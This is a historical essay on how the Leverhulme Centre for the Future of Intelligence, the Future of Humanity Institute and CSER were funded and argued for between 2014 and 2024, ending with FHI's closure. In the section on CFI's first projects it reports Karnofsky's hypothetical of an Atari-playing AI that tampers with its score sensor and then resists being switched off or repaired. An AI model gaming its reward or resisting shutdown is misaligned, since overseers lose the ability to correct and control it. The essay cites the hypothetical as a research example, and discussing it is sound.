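Huw Price described the bid in the Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2020), published as he retired from his chair. He remembered the Trust announcing its competition the week after the Puerto Rico conference, and wrote that it "seemed perfect for us". He was slightly wrong about the date, which Fundermental gives as 10 December 2014, about three weeks before the conference began. He may have been thinking of the Trust's January newsletter. His account makes the bid look like a follow-up to the conference, but people there could already have known that £10 million was on offer.

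Price also recalled that the Trust wanted ideas that might make a difference to the future of humanity. The Trust had asked, less dramatically, for a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. After several years at CSER, Price may have been using its vocabulary to describe the call.

Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER, with help from the humanities centre CRASSH. Price said they could not have combined four universities and so many disciplines without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". Because each university could lead only one bid, Cambridge had to choose theirs as its entry. Cambridge does not seem to have published how it chose or which other ideas it turned down.

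Price and Ghahramani would run the hub in Cambridge. Nick Bostrom would lead the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, the one at Berkeley. Three of these five were AI researchers, whereas the known lead applicants in CSER's failed bid for a European grant in 2013 were two philosophers, an astronomer and an economist.

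Progress in machine learning may have made AI researchers more willing to join such a bid, but the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter could have had the same effect. Shanahan probably needed little persuading, since CSER's *Murray Shanahan on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes him as a CSER adviser.

### A million pounds a year

Cambridge called the grant "unprecedented", although the Trust had offered three other universities the same amount on the same day. Cambridge's grant was at most £1 million a year, shared among four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts.

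At the rates FHI reported in 2014, ten researchers would cost £550,000 a year with bare essentials, or £770,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration. That would leave £230,000 to £450,000 of the £1 million a year for an executive director, other staff and some of the senior academics' time, so the plan was affordable but not lavish. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £1 million in the tenth year would buy only what about £840,000 had bought in the first.

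Split equally, ten posts would give each university two or three researchers, fewer than FHI already had. The grant's length made up for this, because over nine and a half years the posts would provide 95 researcher-years, compared with about 12 from the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things CFI would do was let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject. He hoped to add longer-term funding to the grant.

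The first task was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the research posts to begin in April 2017, sixteen months after the award. Universities often take that long to set up a centre, so the timetable is only weak evidence of the applicants' forecasts. Still, people who expected human-level AI within a few years would have had reason to hurry.

### Why CSER did not simply expand

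CSER already studied AI, but Price later explained that CFI was narrower than CSER because it dealt only with AI, and broader because it did not deal only with risks. He said AI would still present many challenges even if people managed its dangers safely, and he saw no reason to think that the best outcomes would "magically fall into our laps" once the worst had been avoided. *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's profile of Price, likewise described CFI as approaching AI from "perhaps a more positive angle".

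Ó hÉigeartaigh described CSER's AI work as focused on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. In the press release he said CFI would put those concerns in a broader context, which included different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. They could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival, so they fitted better in a centre on AI than in one on existential risk.

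He also wrote that CFI would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda", the research priorities that came out of the January conference. These covered jobs, legal liability and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence, so they already provided an outline for a centre with a wider scope.

In an interview with Mendoza in *Artificial intelligence: a force for good or evil?*, Shanahan said that in the short term the centre would study existing technology, such as driverless cars. They might put lorry drivers out of work, and lawyers would have to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer or the highway authority was responsible for a crash. In the longer term, he wanted to ask what would make life meaningful if people no longer needed to work.

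Imperial would also examine what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called "the space of possible minds", in which human minds are only one kind. Shanahan planned to work on this with Nicky Clayton and Lucy Cheke, Cambridge researchers who study intelligent animals such as crows. If machines reached a human level of thought, people would have to decide whether the machines had rights. Neither Sloman's idea nor the research on crows relied on deep learning, and the question about rights would arise however engineers built the machines.

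A separate centre also made tactical sense. It was a safer bid under the Trust's rule against duplication, and a centre named after existential risk might have put off AI researchers who disliked gloomy predictions. None of the applicants gave these reasons in the announcements, but experienced fundraisers would probably have noticed them.

### The arguments about the stakes

Cambridge opened its press release by observing that human-level intelligence already exists "inside our skulls". It said that science and technology were converging on a future in which computers might have it too, and that some researchers thought this would happen within the century. It did not name the researchers or give any result as evidence of the convergence. Cambridge could have made a bolder claim, because the experts in the surveys Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* had put the chance of human-level machine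 intelligence by 2040 at 50 per cent.

Cambridge then suggested that machines free of biological constraints might become much more intelligent than people. Price had made this argument in his 2013 *New York Times* essay. Trinity College Cambridge, where he was a fellow, used a version closer to his original, mentioning the "metabolic and size limits" of the human brain. The college added that human-level AI "may come sooner than we think", but gave no reason.

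To show why this mattered, Cambridge quoted Russell's view that human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history". He had used almost the same words in May 2014 in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, an article he wrote for The Independent with Hawking and two other physicists. In the next sentence, they warned that it "might also be the last". They also gave examples of recent progress, including self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri. Cambridge left out both the warning and the examples.

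Russell had discussed newer results in a public lecture at CSER on 15 May 2015, probably while the Leverhulme competition was under way. According to a blog post, *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, he spoke of advances that surprised even experienced researchers, including programs that wrote captions for videos and DeepMind's Atari player. In slides with the same title as the lecture, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell listed deep learning in speech, vision and reinforcement learning among the field's "rapid advances". He also wrote that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but that breakthroughs were notoriously hard to predict. Cambridge's applicants could therefore have drawn an argument from deep learning from Russell, who was one of their partners, but they used only his conclusion about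 the stakes.

Cambridge reported Hawking's view that human-level AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". The quotation came from an answer he had written two months earlier, while taking public questions on Reddit, in which he said that current machine learning was not his subject. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange. A recent AI graduate asked whether Hawking was warning about current breakthroughs, in areas such as machine learning, or urging people to prepare early for something in the distant future. Hawking replied, "The latter," and added that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

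He did not keep to that distinction. He had signed the 2014 article, and at CFI's opening he called self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go "signs of what's to come", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016).

Price said that machine intelligence would be one of the century's defining themes but that "we have barely begun to consider its ramifications, good or bad". This claim of neglect was reasonable given how few university posts the subject had, even though FHI had existed for ten years and FLI had just awarded 37 grants. The claim would have been more obviously right in 2005, so recent progress in AI can't have made it true, though it may have made the neglect look more serious.

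These arguments fit together as an estimate of what a centre might be worth:

$$\text{expected benefit} = p \times d \times V$$

Here *p* is the chance that human-level AI arrives, *d* is how much the centre would improve the odds of a good outcome if such AI arrives, and *V* is how much better the good outcome would be than the bad one. Russell and Hawking were saying that *V* is enormous. Price's point suggests that *d* might be fairly large, because a new researcher can often achieve more in a neglected subject than in a crowded one. The opening of the release shows only that *p* is above zero.

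When *V* is large enough, even a small *p* can justify £10 million, so the case could be made without deep learning. But the same reasoning would also support research on many other imaginable catastrophes, and a sceptical reviewer would want some evidence that AI deserved the money more. Recent results could provide that evidence by making human-level AI look more likely, or closer.

### Ghahramani's three examples

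Ghahramani was the only person quoted in the release who offered evidence of this kind. He said that machine learning was advancing "at a tremendous pace" and that machines could now do many mental tasks almost as well as people. His examples were image recognition, translation and driving. He didn't mention deep learning by name, though deep networks had produced most of the recent progress in image recognition and the most promising new work in translation. "Machine learning" also covers probabilistic methods, which let a program represent how uncertain it is and were the subject of much of his own research.

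His claim about images was accurate for the test that researchers cared about most. Microsoft's network had narrowly beaten the usually cited human score in the ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses at the object in each photograph. The human score, an error rate of 5.1 per cent, came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised first and then labelled 1,500 pictures. The categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, which gave a program trained on over a million labelled photographs an advantage over most people. Outside the test, machines made mistakes that no person would. Shanahan described a program that could tell jaguars from leopards and cheetahs but identified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar. Programs have since become much better at naming objects and describing whole scenes.

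"Near-human" overstated the quality of machine translation in December 2015. People could usually tell a machine's translation from a professional's after a few sentences, though today they often can't when both languages are widely spoken. The big public services still relied mainly on statistical systems, which assembled translations from phrases found in earlier human ones. Neural systems were catching up quickly, and one from Montreal was among the best at English-to-German translation in that year's main research competition.

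Driving was Shanahan's weakest example. He thought self-driving cars were not far from being available to consumers. Google's cars could handle ordinary traffic on roads the company had mapped in detail, with a trained person ready to take over. Google told the Californian authorities that its test drivers had to take over 341 times in about 424,000 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, or about once every 1,240 miles. The figure shows that the cars still depended on people, though it doesn't measure safety directly, because many of those takeovers would not have ended in a crash. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but private buyers have waited much longer than Shanahan implied.

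Ghahramani was therefore right about the direction of progress, but in two of his three examples machines did not reach the level he described until later. He concluded only that "we need to understand where this is all leading", and didn't claim that human-level AI was close. Success at separate tasks is weak evidence about general intelligence, because a machine may recognise photographs as well as a person and be unable to do anything else. One method, deep learning, was improving at images, speech, translation and games at the same time, which was stronger evidence, but Ghahramani didn't make that argument in his short statement.

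Shanahan, who also built AI systems, was more sceptical about existing machines. He told Mendoza that even the most sophisticated robot "no more has a mind than your toaster does". He still favoured studying human-level AI because nobody knew whether the research of the time would lead to it, and ignoring the possibility would be reckless.

Recent progress was a much better argument for the centre's short-term work. Companies were already putting machine-learning systems into cars and phones, so someone had to examine the consequences whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. Progress also gave researchers the new problem of explaining a program's decisions, which Imperial planned to work on. People need to know why a computer recommends one medical treatment over another, or why it advises the police to arrest a particular person. Shanahan suggested either designing the underlying method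 so that people can follow its decisions or adding tools to an existing program that show the choices it made.

He spoke of intelligent machines in general, but the difficulty is especially serious with deep learning. If a programmer wrote the rules by hand, they can look up the one that identified the sofa as a jaguar. A deep network has millions of weights that no person chose, and examining them one at a time explains almost nothing. In this part of the plan, advances in machine learning affected what the centre would study as well as how its founders advertised it.

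### Announcements for different readers

Cambridge's main release was for journalists and the general public. It repeatedly mentioned "opportunities and challenges" but never mentioned AI safety, and it ended with Price's praise for Charles Babbage, Alan Turing and Margaret Boden, who all studied at Cambridge. Ghahramani's statement came near the end, after the paragraphs on human history and the fate of humanity. Trinity College left out Ghahramani, Russell and Hawking.

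A day later the Oxford Martin School issued an announcement that was mostly about Oxford. It did not name Price or Ghahramani, or mention any advance in machine learning. Bostrom called FHI "a world-leading pioneer" and said that the money would help it "significantly further scale up" its own research. Ian Goldin, the school's director, was pleased to see the field "growing rapidly and gaining international attention and funding". Price had just told the public that people had barely begun to think about the subject. Both descriptions could be true of a very small field that was expanding fast, but each university chose the one that suited it, since Cambridge was justifying a new centre while Oxford was taking credit for an old one.

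Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre differently again on FLI's website, where many readers already worried about AI. He reproduced the Cambridge release below his own introduction, in which he promised that CFI would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". He thanked FHI, FLI and Musk, and listed upcoming jobs at CFI and other organisations. Someone who read only the Cambridge release might have expected a centre on the social effects of technology, while FLI's readers were told to expect a broader version of CSER's work on AI. CFI's remit covered both, so neither group was misled.

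The recent developments Ó hÉigeartaigh described in his introduction for FLI's readers were a conference, a grants programme and a growing number of jobs. He didn't argue from deep learning, although these readers would probably have followed such an argument more easily than the public would.

Journalists added some context that the universities had left out. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* put Ghahramani's statement after several paragraphs about Google's purchase of DeepMind and the expanding research at Google, Facebook and Apple. Cambridge's release mentions none of those companies, so the article's commercial reason for thinking that AI was moving quickly came from the journalist.

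Price also wrote little about the technology when he looked back in 2020. He wrote that public attitudes to AI had changed more remarkably than attitudes to any other risk CSER studied. When he first invited Jaan Tallinn to Cambridge, the organisers of the lecture series worried that the topic was not serious enough, and some thought it "too flaky". By 2020 everyone wanted to discuss it. Price credited CSER with part of the change and praised the Puerto Rico conference for bringing people together, but he didn't mention any of the results Ghahramani had cited.

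## Opening and expansion, 2016–2018

CFI opened ten months after the Leverhulme Trust announced its award. In the interim, in March 2016, DeepMind's deep-learning program AlphaGo made world news by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Later donors to the three centres had probably heard about the match. The most important new donor was Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI and published much more of its thinking than the Trust had.

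### CFI's first projects

The centre launched on 19 October 2016 in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. The University of Cambridge (2016) announced that its School of Arts and Humanities would host the centre, which would examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term". Stephen Cave became executive director. He had a doctorate in philosophy and nearly a decade's experience as a Foreign Office policy adviser and diplomat (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Stephen Cave*), which was useful for a centre that wanted to work with governments.

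CFI planned to begin with seven projects over three years, as The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) reported. Some were practical, such as those on regulating autonomous weapons and on policy and responsible innovation. Adrian Weller, who had won a small grant from the Future of Life Institute the year before, led the project on trust and transparency, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016).

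Other projects were closer to philosophy. Huw Price led Agents and Persons, which had three strands, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's job advertisement, *Research Associate in the study of AI*. One was about whether AI systems would always be tools or whether some would be persons with rights. Another was about how even a tool, if capable enough, might change people's sense of what a person is. The third was about whether researchers could learn anything about machines from corporations and nations, which already act without being human.

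Marta Halina led Kinds of Intelligence, which took up Murray Shanahan's interest in the range of possible minds. In *Job* (2016), an advertisement from the day before the launch, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) said the project would map biological, artificial and hybrid intelligences. CFI hoped the map would lead to better forecasts of artificial general intelligence. This was an ambitious goal for a comparison of animals and computers, but forecasters lacked an agreed account of general intelligence.

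Another early project dealt with value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an example the same year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A much more capable version of DeepMind's Atari player, with access to the world outside the game, might discover that it could get the highest score by tampering with the sensor that reports the score. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. The system would be following its designers' instructions but not their intentions. The example draws on reinforcement learning, but a badly specified goal could cause the same problem in a program written by hand.

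CFI recruited its first researchers over the following year. Karina Vold was a research fellow on Kinds of Intelligence from 2017 to 2020, according to CFI's *Kinds of intelligence*. Sarah Dillon came from the English faculty to help lead AI Narratives, a project with the Royal Society on how people portray AI and the effects of those portrayals. It would also run from 2017 to 2020, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that CFI would let people expect lasting careers in the subject. But although the centre's grant ran for ten years, the posts it advertised for Agents and Persons and for Kinds of Intelligence were for three years, with those for Kinds of Intelligence described as three years "in the first instance".

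### Hawking and the game of Go

Stephen Hawking opened the centre with a speech of only a few minutes (Hawking 2016, *LCFI Launch*). He began by arguing that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers could in theory match and exceed human intelligence. He then said that AI research was progressing rapidly and attracting enormous investment, and gave self-driving cars and "a computer winning at the game of Go" as examples of recent progress.

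That computer was AlphaGo, a deep-learning program, though Hawking did not name it, its makers or the player it had beaten. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to search them all. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it needed to examine only a small fraction of the possibilities.

When Cambridge announced the award in December 2015, Zoubin Ghahramani cited image recognition, translation and driving. At the launch ten months later, Hawking cited AlphaGo's victory, by then a better-known example. The Trust had decided to fund the centre before the public knew that AlphaGo existed, though someone who first heard of CFI from reports of the launch might easily have assumed that the victory had helped bring it about.

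The new example of Go also changed little in the University of Cambridge's argument. The university's article on the launch repeated, much as it had in 2015, that researchers took seriously the possibility of human-level machines within this century, and it mentioned Go only when quoting Hawking.

Hawking ended by recalling that in 2014 he and a few others had called for more research on AI's risks, and said he was glad "that someone was listening to me!" He was joking at a party, and the Trust had never given his appeal as a reason for the award, though the appeal did come first.

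### A European grant about precaution

FHI had meanwhile won money from the European Research Council, which rejected CSER's first large bid. In August 2015 the council awarded Nick Bostrom €2 million, then about £1.5 million, to find a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015).

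The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that people should hold back from something that might cause grave harm until scientists know more. According to the project's description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the principle has two difficulties. The first is that finding out more can itself be dangerous, as with experiments that make viruses spread more easily. The second is that the principle ignores moral uncertainty, although many decisions depend on questions such as how much people alive today owe to future generations.

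Bostrom's team planned to combine work on moral uncertainty with the theory of voting, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*. One way is to treat rival moral theories as voters and weight their votes by how plausible each theory seems. The team would then add methods for handling uncertainty about facts, including about whether a scientific model is correct.

The description gave three technologies as examples: geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence. The publications that CORDIS lists for *Uncertainty and Precaution* include two that are not mainly about AI. One is about dangerous information in biology. The other, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), is about the possibility that humanity will one day invent something that destroys civilisation by default.

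Bostrom had been a lead applicant on the failed 2013 bid, which proposed a new science of existential risk. The successful bid addressed a question that philosophers and decision theorists already considered part of their fields. This difference seems a likelier explanation for the outcome than two more years of progress in machine learning, which would have helped with only one of the three examples. Bostrom had also published *Superintelligence* between the two bids, and the reviewers would surely have heard of it.

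### Open Philanthropy's case for FHI

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that it had recommended £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support for FHI. Nick Beckstead, who had once worked at the institute, investigated the grant.

FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, enough to cover about sixteen months' spending instead of four. Its income and spending were each about £1 million a year, and most of the income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. Larger reserves would allow FHI to offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, and to keep a researcher on when one grant ended before another began. In 2014 it had used up savings to do this for two people. Most of the remaining £620,000 would pay for new junior staff. The total also included an earlier grant to hire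 Piers Millett, a specialist in biosecurity.

Beckstead's main reason was Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he considered FHI's most significant work and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI. He hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He thought FHI's other researchers had unusual breadth and philosophical skill, and shared the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also valued FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind. FHI was ready to use the money, which mattered because Open Philanthropy's small staff could not easily investigate enough grants to use all the money it had to give.

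Open Philanthropy was blunt about its doubts, even though FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication. It thought that the junior researchers had little guidance from a senior colleague, that FHI had little experience of policy, and that FHI's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited". It was pleased that some recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning.

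Open Philanthropy's most serious doubt was about what FHI could achieve with more money. Much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, but he already had funding and gave junior staff relatively little guidance. If his time limited the institute's output, doubling its income would produce much less than twice as much good work. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the hope that the grant would increase his output. Open Philanthropy did not explain how a larger reserve would do that, though perhaps it would spare him some fundraising.

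Open Philanthropy's case for funding FHI thus depended mostly on people. The page lists FHI's existing funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals, but FHI lacked money it could use freely. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on AI strategy. It did not argue that AI was advancing quickly. The closest it came was describing DeepMind as one of the leading developers of AI, which explains why the collaboration was worth having.

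### Where deep learning came in

Open Philanthropy had made that argument the year before, when it explained why AI would be a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could do so without matching people at everything, for example by doing the work of scientists or most paid jobs.

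Karnofsky's estimate relied heavily on deep learning. He asked whether AI would need a separate insight for each kind of task or whether a few methods would work for nearly all of them. Most earlier progress had seemed to require separate insights, but deep learning was evidence that a few methods might be enough, because one general approach had improved several abilities at once. In a standard test of transcribing telephone conversations, the error rate fell from about 24 to 16 per cent in 2011, when researchers adopted deep networks, and to about 8 per cent by 2015. Karnofsky also listed image recognition, the Atari player and AlphaGo, though he allowed that AlphaGo might be less surprising than it looked, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

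He left out self-driving cars, an example that both Ghahramani and Hawking used, because his technical advisers did not think AI researchers had found them especially impressive or surprising.

The advisers were three younger researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and their colleagues had been listing the kinds of reasoning that machines still could not do. The list was not obviously long, and better deep learning might handle many of the items. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. He admitted that the three were his friends and not a representative sample of the field. He still trusted their detailed discussions more than surveys of experts, who he suspected mostly answered without much thought. He published little of those discussions, so his readers had to take them on trust.

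The 10 per cent figure mattered because Karnofsky distrusted arguments that multiply a tiny probability by enormous stakes. Cambridge's case for CFI could hold even if human-level AI was very unlikely, provided the stakes were high enough. Karnofsky wanted a probability he could defend after investigating it, and deep learning gave him much of his evidence. In the companion essay on philanthropy, he wrote that AI would still be important enough to be a focus area if he thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, but that Open Philanthropy would rank it lower.

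The shorter timescale also weakened his old objection that AI would change so much before it became transformative that earlier safety research would be useless. That was less of a worry if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and grow out of existing methods.

Karnofsky had changed his mind about the danger mainly because of how experts responded to arguments about it, rather than because of deep learning. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he had heard about the risks of AI in 2007 and had assumed for years that experts ignored them because they had good counterarguments. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, as they had mostly ignored similar arguments before. Instead, Stuart Russell and others supported it, and the critics did not produce the strong objections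 he had been waiting for. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that hardly anyone with the relevant expertise had thought the question through.

He gave deep learning a smaller part in this change, for reasons unrelated to speed. In 2012 he had argued that advanced AI would probably be a tool, like a program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought an agent, which acts on its own to reach a goal, was more dangerous but less likely. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than he had supposed. Deep networks were also hard to understand, so people might not be able to check what an agent built with them was doing.

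Karnofsky says he accepted early in 2015 that the danger was real and changed his mind about timing over the rest of that year. Deep learning therefore probably influenced the size of Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI from 2016 onwards more than its contribution to the 2015 grants programme. FHI's $2 million grant came out of that larger commitment. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports that Open Philanthropy gave about $40 million in 2017 to reduce risks from AI, including $30 million to the AI company OpenAI.

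This is also the best evidence from any funder that Bostrom's book brought FHI money. Open Philanthropy chose FHI partly because of the book, whose reception had already helped persuade the funder to work on AI.

### The Governance of AI Program and the award of 2018

In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up the Governance of AI Program. Its premise was that even if researchers learned how to make AI safe, governments and companies might fail to apply that knowledge. Sandberg recalls that it eventually became FHI's largest team.

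Open Philanthropy's March 2017 page does not mention the programme, but the general support grant later helped pay for it, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, the funder's page on its larger award of July 2018. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he wanted more institutions to study AI strategy and policy, so Open Philanthropy presumably had no objection to this use of the grant. FHI could start the work without first writing a proposal.

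The 2018 award was about eight times as large as the 2017 grant and was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The University of Oxford reported the amount as up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and the rest dependent on hiring, while the figure at the top of Open Philanthropy's page is $12,250,810.

That figure is only what Open Philanthropy had committed when it last revised the amount, in January 2021. The page also gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, about £130,000 more than Oxford's figure. One of the page's five revisions may explain the difference. At $1.30 to the pound, the committed sum was worth about £9.4 million, or 70 per cent of the maximum.

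Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring, but he doesn't say how much. If Open Philanthropy committed nothing after January 2021, at least £4 million of the maximum never reached FHI. Any committed money that the institute didn't spend would add to the unspent total.

Open Philanthropy gave hardly any reasons for its 2018 funding, but said it was for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy, FHI's name for the study of which large-scale issues matter most for humanity's long-term future. The biggest parts would pay for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity researchers, and the Governance of AI Program. Only the last was specifically about AI. The plan also partly answered the doubt of 2017, since other people would run these programmes and FHI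 would depend less on Bostrom's attention.

FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led, began in 2018 and gave young researchers two years to explore. FHI also started paying for doctoral students in departments including law and zoology. Ó hÉigeartaigh had counted 16 full-time staff in 2015, and shortly before the pandemic there were around 40, along with interns and visitors. Sandberg remembers research meetings with standing room only.

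### CSER in the same years

CSER had eight researchers in August 2016 and grew more slowly. Its Templeton grant ran only until September 2018. Much of its work still had little to do with AI. In 2017, for example, Bonnie Wintle and many co-authors published a list of 20 emerging issues in biological engineering. CSER had hired her to organise early warnings of this sort.

CSER's best-known work on AI from this period was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), a joint report with FHI on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the next few years. Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage of FHI led the report, which had 26 authors. To illustrate how fast AI was improving, it showed a row of faces generated by deep networks, from a blurred grey image of 2014 to a convincing portrait of 2017. Because the report was about the next few years, it had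 to start from what programs could already do, whereas CSER's Templeton application had mentioned no recent advance in AI.

### What each kind of money allowed

By 2018 the three centres had between them tried most of the ways of funding such work.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton to CSER | £1.8m | 2015–2018 | A defined project |
| European Research Council to FHI | €2m | To March 2021 | A defined project |
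| Leverhulme to CFI | Up to £10m | Ten years | A centre on AI, with four universities |
| Open Philanthropy to FHI, 2017 | £1.6m | Open | None |
| Open Philanthropy to FHI, 2018 | Up to £13.4m | Three years | Named programmes, part dependent on hiring |

Project grants could cover a wide range of work if the application worded the question broadly, as Bostrom's did. A paper on inventions that could destroy civilisation, for example, fitted into a project about precaution. But FHI could not have used the European grant to keep an AI researcher employed between contracts, and CSER could not have used the Templeton grant to build up reserves.

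The ten-year grant fixed CFI's subject but let the centre change its projects, which allowed a literary scholar to join what had started as a group of philosophers and computer scientists. It also let other funders extend the centre's work. Halina and colleagues won a separate grant to compare creativity in animals and machines, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Creative Intelligence* describes this work as an extension of Kinds of Intelligence. The collaborators included Shanahan, Russell and Adrian Currie, a philosopher who had worked at CSER. CFI could not grow quickly on £1 million a year divided among four universities.

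General support let FHI act before it had a proposal that reviewers would like, and the Governance of AI Program is the clearest result. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, which is true of the 2017 grant but only loosely true of the 2018 award, which had named programmes and conditions on hiring. The funding also made FHI dependent on one donor. In the spring of 2017, most of FHI's money still came from academic grants. Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy had promised it up to £4.5 million a year, more than four times its previous annual budget. Over three years, this could total more than the Leverhulme Trust had offered CFI for ten. To use it all, FHI would have to hire much faster than Oxford's philosophy faculty was used to.

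## What became of the three centres, 2019–2026

FHI began 2019 with more money promised to it than ever before, but Oxford closed it in April 2024. The two Cambridge centres, which had smaller grants, are still open. Interest in AI, FHI's best-known subject, was higher than ever when FHI closed, about seventeen months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, so falling interest can't explain the closure.

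### Money that FHI could not spend

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the university employed its researchers. Even when a donor paid for a post, the faculty had to process the appointment. According to Sandberg, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. Asterisk dates the hiring freeze to late that year and adds that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions.

FHI's staffing policy made a hiring freeze especially damaging. FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts so that it could take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 per cent of them. At that rate, with no new recruits, a staff of 40 would shrink to about 12 within three years. The decline was probably slower, since some of the 40 had already received extensions and FHI now had more reason to keep people. But by June 2022 the headcount had fallen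 back to its 2017 level.

FHI also lost projects because of administrative difficulties. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, led a team forecasting the spread of Covid-19 and wanted to expand it to warn countries about a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the expansion never happened because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers and accepting the grant through the university was too difficult. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

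The Governance of AI team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions, but that the move was also partly a success, because FHI had always meant to start new subjects and then let them become independent. Still, FHI lost much of its work on AI policy a year before the release of ChatGPT increased governments' demand for it.

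### FHI's account and Oxford's

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. All the former staff Tom Ough interviewed for Asterisk believed the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. Nick Bostrom described a culture clash with philosophers, who expected to replace a teacher of ancient philosophy every forty years, while he wanted to hire quickly for questions that kept changing.

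The faculty had complaints too. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Administrators reprimanded its staff for using the wrong email program and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These complaints were petty, but people who had worked at FHI agreed that it handled the relationship badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

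The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open when Asterisk published its history of FHI in November 2024. This suggests that the faculty's rules alone did not necessarily force FHI to close.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent in 1996, in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He published the email himself and apologised, calling it disgusting. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, but by then FHI had spent more than half a year without a working director.

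His senior colleagues discussed appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics department, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because the staff valued their connection with Oxford. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

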